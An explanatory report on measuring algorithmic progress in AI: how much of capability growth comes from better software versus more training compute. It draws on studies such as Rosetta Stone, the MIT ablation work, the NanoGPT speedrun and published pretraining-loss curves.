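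The paper's preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year. This is the source of the widely cited figure of 3x. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

Small changes in the rate compound into large differences. Ho and colleagues estimated in their 2024 paper that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so software supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute. The 22,000-fold estimate pools the ten best versions of the formula, which give a slightly faster rate than halving the compute needed every 8.4 months. That slower rate would give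 a gain of only about 7,400-fold over nine years. The researchers warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

They also measured software's share of the improvement in prediction itself. As in the test of old and new SAT solvers, that share depends on whether one adds compute or better methods first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders. In the SAT test, software accounts for either 41 or 111 of the 138 additional formulas, depending on the order, and the average is 76, or 55%. For language models, the method attributed between 5% and 40% of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. Between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, for example, scale accounted for about 93% of the improvement.

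This estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from RL and longer reasoning. It is a reasonable estimate of how quickly developers learned to predict text with less compute, but probably too low for how quickly they learned to make useful models with less compute.

### Benchmarks on one scale

Newer estimates use benchmarks instead of loss, so they include gains from later stages of training. In *Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues built their common scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer. They fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope so that an S-shaped formula predicted the real scores as closely as possible.

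Epoch AI compares the method to the Elo system in chess, which can rate puzzles as well as players. Two players who have never met can be compared if they have played some of the same opponents, and two models that took different benchmarks can be compared if other models took both. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the benchmark results and is not assumed.

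To separate compute from software, the researchers used a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the capability that extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Fitting one line to all models makes k too high, because newer models have both more compute and better methods. The researchers therefore estimated k within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that Meta trained the four sizes in each generation with the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168.

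With that slope, fivefold growth in compute should add 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of capability a year. The most capable models actually gained about 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.28 for software. The paper's own figure, from models with known compute, is 0.297. Dividing 0.297 by the slope and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

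That conversion makes the result very sensitive to k. The three Llama generations gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply yearly gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1- to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which are not always the most capable, and got about 9-fold a year. A 6-fold yearly gain is a sensible middle estimate, but it depends mostly on twelve models from one company.

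### Catching up with a level already reached

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the well-known estimates. Its method is much closer to the AlexNet test. It takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the first model to reach that score, then the first to reach it with less compute, and so on. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate at which the required compute falls.

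The analysis repeats this for scores from 5 to 60, using models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. MIRI also gives an overall forecast of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold. The individual slopes range from about 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45, and some depend on only two or three models.

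One reader objected that inefficient models were driving the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had reached their scores with huge amounts of compute, so almost any successor would look like a large advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, matched Grok 3's level with far less estimated compute about a week later, too soon for training methods to have improved that much. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted that the two models were not the main cause but noted that removing them had still changed the average substantially. The median is therefore the better figure, and the very large spread between score levels is a stronger reason for doubt than any one model.

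Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on the index, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length, and it wrote about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the reduction in training compute therefore came from using more compute to produce answers.

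A developer who is catching up can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's performance and used 3% of its training compute. The smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. A company with the most capable model has no better model to learn from, so distillation does much less to raise the highest level of capability.

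The rate of catching up matters most for who can build a given capability and how soon. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that falling compute requirements would undermine any rule based on a compute threshold. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a 3-fold gain cuts the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, and a 16-fold gain cuts it to about 6 × 10²⁴.

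### Software's share at three different rates

The shares below come from combining three of the estimates with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports.

| Software gain a year | Source of the estimate | Growth in effective compute a year | Software's share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 15-fold | 41% |
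| 6-fold | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 30-fold | 53% |
| 16-fold | Catching up with an earlier score | 80-fold | 63% |

The shares differ much less than the rates because the shares are calculated from logarithms. A software gain more than five times as large raises the share by only 22 percentage points. "Roughly half" is therefore a fairly safe summary if software improves several-fold a year, but people who accept it can still differ widely on how fast effective compute is growing.

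The 41% estimate combines a rate measured over eleven years of pretraining with a recent rate of growth in compute, so it is of little use for models that rely heavily on RL. The 53% estimate has the best-matched numerator and denominator, since both describe leading models, but the 1- to 50-fold range for software gives shares anywhere from zero to 71%. The 63% estimate would be right only if leading developers improved their own methods as fast as their followers reduced the compute needed to match the leaders' models. Distillation makes that unlikely, so 63% is probably too high for the most capable models.

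These percentages don't predict how fast AI would improve if developers stopped adding compute. Some methods bring larger savings in larger training runs, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may therefore explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

### Why compute and software are hard to separate

Software's share is hard to estimate mainly because compute and methods have improved together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that training compute and the length of the tasks that models can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Suppose that every developer used exactly five times as much compute each year and that capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Let k be the capability gained each time the natural log of effective compute rises by one.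 If k were 0.3, compute would account for 0.48 of those units, and software would be improving only 1.25-fold a year. If k were 0.1, compute would account for 0.16, and software would be improving 49-fold a year. Both values of k would produce the same capability curve.

Separating software gains from the effect of added compute requires models that depart from the trend of rising compute, and developers seldom train them. According to a comment in an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, techniques for large models often do worse than older ones in small training runs, so few people use the latest methods at small scale. With data limited in this way, estimates can depend heavily on the choice of statistical method. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, fitting one slope to all the models gave software gains of about 3-fold a year, while fitting compute and release date together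 gave about 20-fold.

Parker Whitfill, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), objects that the 2024 paper treats software quality as depending only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

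Suppose a company with excellent methods can lead the field with a modest training run, while a rival with poor methods needs far more data to keep up. A researcher who knows only the size, date and loss of each model will find that the larger run produced hardly any improvement, and will conclude that data and compute matter little. The only other explanation in this formula for the large improvement in models over the years is software progress, so the estimate of software progress will be too high. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimate will be too low.

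Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of improvement of 45% a year. The standard analysis estimated 93% when better methods went with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with larger ones (a correlation of 0.5). He cautioned that these figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

His evidence that the real error is upward comes from β, the exponent that sets how fast loss falls as training data grow. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper's fit to published models gave 0.04. The estimated rate of software progress has β in the denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Dividing the 2024 rate of 0.99 a year on a log scale by nine gives 0.11, or software improvement of about 12% a year. With physical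 compute growing fivefold, software's share of the growth would then be about 6%, not 41%.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data, but Anson Ho, who co-wrote that paper, later conceded in an overview for Epoch AI that the argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that software improves several-fold a year, partly because different approaches give similar rates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the approaches use published models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

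The *Rosetta Stone* paper answers this objection better, though its estimate was not designed to. It estimates the slope within one generation of Llama models, which keeps the methods fixed, so differences between companies can't distort the result. However, a slope from Llama may not apply to OpenAI's or Google's models. Whitfill recommends running experiments that vary compute or methods at random, or finding events that changed how much compute a developer used without affecting its methods.

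### Errors in what researchers measure

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but overestimating the newest models most makes compute growth look too fast and the software gain too small. With the *Rosetta Stone* slope and capability growth of 0.55 units a year, true compute growth of threefold instead of fivefold a year would raise the estimated software gain from about 5-fold to about 9-fold a year. This is a realistic possibility, since Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high.

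Better data also counts as software in all these estimates. In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues could not tell whether models needed less text because the methods had improved or because the text had. The distinction matters a great deal for estimating how much progress comes from research ideas, because better data may come from paying experts to write it or from running a larger model to generate it. It isn't needed to estimate how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

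Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them much better at other tasks, and analysts would count the higher scores as software progress. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested for this by fitting capabilities separately on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish and on benchmarks they don't mention. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. At a slope of 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of training compute. If real, the effect would be noticeable but small compared with a sixfold gain every year.

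Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of capability began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared, but scores on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, did not. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Part of the recent gain may therefore be specific to the kinds of tasks developers train for.

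The estimates also cover later training incompletely, because companies publish very little about the compute they use for it. Ho's best guess for all training, in the Epoch AI overview, is that software improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. This figure is a judgment, but the residual method gives a similar one for the period since April 2024. Capability has grown by about 0.69 units a year since then. If compute still grew fivefold a year and k stayed at 0.168, software would have improved about 12-fold a year.

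The same arithmetic does not work for the most recent models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. Doubling the 0.69 units while leaving k and the growth in compute unchanged implies that software is improving about 700-fold a year, which is hard to believe. More likely, k has changed. The estimate of k comes from Llama models of 2023 and 2024, whose developers spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining, so it may not reflect how much compute adds in models that depend much more on RL.

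## What improves when compute is held fixed

An experiment can separate the effects of compute and better methods, which are mixed together in published models. A researcher trains models with an old training method and a new one, using a small run and a large run for each, and compares the four results.

The scores below are invented. The large run uses 16 times as much compute as the small one, and with the old method each doubling of compute adds 2 points.

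| Training method | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 18 |
| New method that helps equally at every scale | 14 | 22 |
| New method that helps only at large scale | 10 | 22 |

A method that helps equally at every scale adds 4 points in both runs, as much as a fourfold increase in compute. Developers could gain those points without buying another chip. If the method helps only at large scale, a developer limited to small runs gains nothing from it. For published models, usually only two of the four scores are available, the old method's in a small run and the new method's in a large run. Those scores are 10 and 22 in both cases, so a chart of past progress can't show whether the method helps at every scale or only at large scale.

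A formula makes the difference more exact. Suppose the loss above the floor is a/C^p with the old method and b/C^q with the new one, where C is compute. To match a new-method run of C operations, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

compute-equivalent gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute.

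### What each change saves on a small model

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group based mostly at MIT, comes closest to running this test on language models. The researchers began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which use all the earlier tokens in a passage at once and learn which ones matter for predicting the next. In a procedure called ablation, the researchers replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

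| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting weights | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 |
| A newer nonlinear function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

These gains did not multiply, as analysts usually assume they do. Multiplying the individual results for four components gave a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but when the researchers reverted all four together, the measured loss was 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

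The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one old part into a modern design therefore exaggerates how much the new part contributed. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the penalty for reverting the four components was 2.7-fold, much closer to the prediction.

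Some improvements are hard to test on small models, so the researchers took estimates from other work. These suggest a gain of up to 2-fold from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token. Better data might give a 3-fold gain, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a 1.6-fold gain. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from published models.

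Ablation on small models also misses improvements that save little arithmetic but make large runs possible. For example, the newer schedules and normalization steps make training more stable, and some software techniques let developers split a model across thousands of chips.

### The Transformer's growing lead

To find out whether gains change with scale, the researchers trained families of modern Transformers (1.6 to 29 million weights) and LSTMs (1.6 to 20.5 million weights) on the same text. As compute C increased, the loss above the floor fell as 86.2/C^0.093 for the Transformers and 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTMs. These formulas give the four results of the test.

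| Network | Loss above the floor at 10¹⁶ operations | At 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 2.26 |

The Transformer performs better at both scales, and its lead grows with compute. By these formulas, an LSTM needs roughly 15 times as much compute to match the Transformer's result at 10¹⁶ operations and nearly 40 times as much at 10¹⁷. The paper reports the same pattern at fixed levels of loss, with the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 times as efficient at reaching 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an efficiency gain of about 77 times.

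Most other changes apparently help about equally at every scale in this range, while the change of architecture helps more as runs get larger. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and Transformers trained with plain gradient descent improved at almost the same rate as those trained with AdamW.

The researchers identified one other change that depends on scale, a switch in how developers divide compute between weights and text. Under the rule that OpenAI published in 2020, the number of weights grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. The two rules lead to similar models at moderate scale and then diverge. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical for a notable model in 2023, the researchers calculate that the newer rule reduces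 the compute needed 3.7-fold, using the constants Hoffmann and colleagues first published. With Besiroglu and colleagues' later corrections to those constants, the reduction is about 2.4-fold.

The researchers then extrapolated these gains to the 2023 budget. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the new division of compute between weights and text for 3.7, and the changes that help equally at every scale for 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this gain. The estimated improvement is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study of published models. The 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from data, tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

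The choice of baseline also changes the measured rate of progress. Suppose developers invent nothing new after 2023 and train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute every year. Their algorithmic efficiency would appear to rise about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs grow, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Using the LSTM comparison to forecast software progress would therefore mean expecting gains from software that actually came from additional hardware.

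### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest Transformers in the experiment used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, judging by their size and the amount of training text. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range, so their 88% share is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total.

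The LSTM baseline is another weak point. The researchers used a single-layer LSTM, which beat a two-layer version at every size they tried. They found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas people in the field had spent years learning to scale Transformers. A similar effort might have improved the LSTM's exponent, and the Transformer's lead would then grow more slowly.

The experiment shows that the gain from changing a model's architecture can depend on scale. It doesn't measure how much of today's progress depends on scale, since it covers no changes after 2023 and no reinforcement learning. It also didn't test better data, which may help more at some scales than at others.

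### Whether researchers chose methods that favor scale

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider what scale dependence would mean if compute stopped growing. They write the usual assumption as

capability = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

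Under the alternative formula, a better method helps only until A equals T. If both are 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. Raising A to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the usual formula and does nothing under the alternative. If T then rises to 1,000 as well, both formulas give a million. Under the alternative, the tenfold increase in compute produces a hundredfold gain because it also lets the better method take effect. If compute stopped growing, capability would stagnate once A reached T, however good the methods became.

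Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT results show conclusively that the usual formula is wrong. That is fair for the LSTM and the Transformer at small scale, but too strong for today's frontier models, which are far outside the range the experiment tested.

Another possible explanation of the results is that researchers developed methods that favor large runs because they expected their runs to keep getting larger. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only with far more compute than they could buy, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers would have a stronger reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives affect which technologies people develop.

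One of the MIT researchers concedes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the study covered improvements that had turned out to be historically important, which were naturally the ones that worked as developers scaled up. Methods that worked well only at a fixed size would have dropped out of use and therefore out of the sample.

This explanation weakens the argument that software progress would stop if hardware growth stopped. But it doesn't show that progress would continue at the old rate. The best methods for small runs may offer smaller gains, and nobody has yet seen the whole field work for years under fixed compute.

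### Larger models with the same training compute

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is slightly more than half of the actual rate. The estimate assumes that better software adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. The researchers wanted to test this assumption among leading models but did not have enough data.

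A rougher comparison used models trained with nearly equal compute. It covered 19 levels of compute, each including models within a factor of about 1.4 on either side. Across these levels, the best capability rose at a median rate of about 0.4 units a year, with rates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6.

If software helped much more at large scale, those rates should increase with compute, but they show no steady increase. The fastest rate, 1.6, came from the smallest level, around 10²³ operations. The two largest levels, around 4 × 10²⁶, both showed 1.2, but each contained only three models. Most rates in between were 0.2 to 0.8. Neighboring levels also share many models, so the 19 results are not independent. This evidence is too noisy to settle the question, though a strong and uniform effect of scale would probably have been visible.

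The comparison also counts any benefit from longer reasoning as better software, and the timing of releases can distort the results. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

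The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides much more detailed data. Contestants train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The model may use about 124 million weights for each token, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, and the target is the loss that a reproduction of that model reached. Because the chips, text and target are fixed, faster times come from better software.

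| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds |

METR's original analysis (2026) covers the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records amount to a 31-fold speedup. The next record, also set in March, was 85.56 seconds. In June, the company Recursive announced in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that an automated research system had set a new record. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, the system cut the time from 79.7 seconds, the best human result, to 77.5. This brought the total speedup since 2024 to about 35-fold.

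METR sorted the changes by origin, with help from an AI model. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold. Most of the early records came from catching up with published research, as contributors adopted newer ways of encoding word positions, stabilizing the network and passing information between its layers. One record came from switching to a newly released library, which made training 30% faster.

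The most influential invention was Muon, a rule for adjusting weights. Unlike AdamW, which scales each weight's adjustment separately, Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and balances the whole adjustment so that a few dominant patterns don't crowd out the rest. Later inventions include a table that gives the network information about pairs of neighboring tokens.

Nearly all of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The contest's starting code already used its chips well, so there was little left to gain that way. In the matrix multiplication example, better use of the chip produced the whole gain.

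The headline speedup exaggerates how fast software improved. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but most of it came from applying ideas that other researchers had published since 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The MIT experiments imply almost the same rate for runs of around 10¹⁸ operations, although the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two for the years they both cover. After most of the earlier ideas had been applied, the record fell from about 3 minutes in January 2025 to 86 seconds in March 2026, a speedup of roughly 1.9-fold a year.

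Rates of 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year are well below most estimates for leading models, but they exceed the 1.3-fold yearly growth in computation per dollar and the 1.4-fold yearly growth of a transistor count that doubles every two years. They exclude gains from better training text, which the contest doesn't allow. The *Dark energy* post very roughly estimates that better data and better use of it could raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

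The gains have not obviously begun to run out. A later METR analysis (2026), based on interviews with two prolific contributors, estimated that cutting the time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work. The effort behind each successful change seems to have stayed fairly stable. At that rate, halving the time takes about 70 such cuts, or 1,100 hours. METR calls these estimates highly uncertain and finds the stability somewhat surprising, since each improvement would normally be harder to find than the last.

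The speedrun is a good test of progress at a fixed small scale but a poor guide to large models. Contestants tune their code to one model size, one text dataset and one target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. Still, the gains have been similar for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, though slightly larger for the smaller models. The rules limit only the final run, so contestants can use unlimited compute on the experiments that lead to it.

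Muon came from a small contest, and the Chinese companies behind Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 both used it to train frontier-scale models. This is evidence that researchers can find important improvements without very large runs.

### Developers with less compute

Chinese laboratories provide a full-scale but much messier test. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The estimate compares single sites, not all the computing capacity a laboratory can use, but it suggests a large gap.

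Suppose a developer has 7% of a rival's training compute and equally good methods. By a rough calculation using the slope from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, its model would score 0.168 × ln(1/0.07), or about 0.45 units, lower. Leading models have gained that much in eight to ten months, so compute alone could explain a lag of that length. Only a shorter lag would suggest that the smaller developer had better methods or some other help. If the newest methods work best at large scale, the expected lag is longer.

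A Chinese model came close to the top in one 2026 comparison. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 models working autonomously on a version of the speedrun limited to the rule for adjusting weights. It scored each model by how much of a set performance gap its best result closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%, Claude Opus 5 53.6%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 52.2%. Another Chinese model, Qwen3.8 Max, closed 24.6%, level with xAI's Grok 4.5. The comparison covers one narrow task, and the software around a model also affects its score. Kimi K3 closed only 45.8% with a different set of tools.

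A Chinese developer could match the leading American models on every task without finding more efficient methods, by distilling its model from a larger one.

Analysts can't easily correct for distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models they believed to be distilled from their main analysis, but they pointed out that companies often don't disclose the practice. Even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it appeared, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When they included the distilled models, their estimate of software progress fell only from about 6-fold to about 5-fold a year. This suggests that distillation has a limited effect on the overall trend, though it could make a very large difference for any one company.

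Copying methods has a similar effect. A developer who reads that a technique worked in a large run can adopt it without repeating the failed experiments. Muon passed from a public contest to Chinese companies this way, and many techniques pass between companies through papers, open models and employees who change jobs. A company that stays close behind with much less compute therefore shows that developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but not that anyone could have reached it first with that amount. If the largest runs stopped growing, smaller developers could keep closing the gap by copying, but once they caught up, further progress would depend on new methods.

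## Where loss, compute and capability have moved apart

Most estimates of how compute and software contribute to AI progress come from outsiders, who have to guess how much compute the leading developers use. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of successive models, and Anthropic also gave an upper limit for the training compute of most of its recent ones. These figures show that researchers can no longer measure one of loss, compute and capability and calculate the other two. That calculation relies on extra compute lowering loss by a predictable amount, and on lower loss raising capability by a predictable amount.

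### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measures loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and 0.76 to 47%.

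These changes in loss look small next to the changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of intermediate steps in its reasoning. Models with a loss below 0.8 brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

Pachocki lists several weaknesses of loss as a measure. Companies test on different datasets and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare. Predicting the next token isn't a task anyone needs done. Reasoning at length greatly improves a model's answers but leaves its loss unchanged. And nobody knows what loss even a perfect predictor would have on the test data.

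Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much progress a given fall in loss represents. If the floor is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the loss above it. In the scaling law fitted to DeepMind's models, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the loss above the floor, so this fall would be equivalent to using about 12 times the compute. If the floor is 0.7, the same fall removed 71% and would be equivalent to using about 1,000 times the compute. Both figures are rough because the scaling law describes general text, not code.

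### The sharp fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year for more than three years, until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on the method of fitting the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. The steeper line covers less than a year, so it rests on only a few models. The difference in rates matters for forecasts, since loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one.

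OpenAI attributes the sharp fall mainly to several years of investment in research and compute that produced results within a few months. It gives automation a smaller part of the credit, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's researchers suddenly became seven times as productive.

GPT-4.5 supports that account. It reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, a year before the trend changed, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss. So OpenAI could already train a model with a lower loss than GPT-4, but most of its 2025 releases had a loss close to GPT-4's. The flat stretch probably reflects what the company chose to build as well as the difficulty of improving pretraining. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model, which existed by November 2026,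 loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, nearly twice the old rate but about a quarter of the new one.

Anthropic's curve also suggests that OpenAI was partly catching up. Techkoll reports that METR added a comparison to its analysis after Anthropic published its figures. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had still been falling beforehand while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different datasets, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

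Part of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measures loss. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 900. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new one splits it into 900 tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change would hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early trend look too flat. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

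The choice of dataset could matter too. OpenAI concedes that the set is small, and a developer that adds more code to its training text will lower its loss on code faster than on other text. However, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same dataset with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's codebase, so the low recent figures are less likely to come from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data.

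### Equal loss, unequal capability

In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares loss with capability using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
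|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

Anthropic added many internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but they agree fairly well for these models. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores about 129, o1 about 143 and o3 about 147. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore doesn't come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

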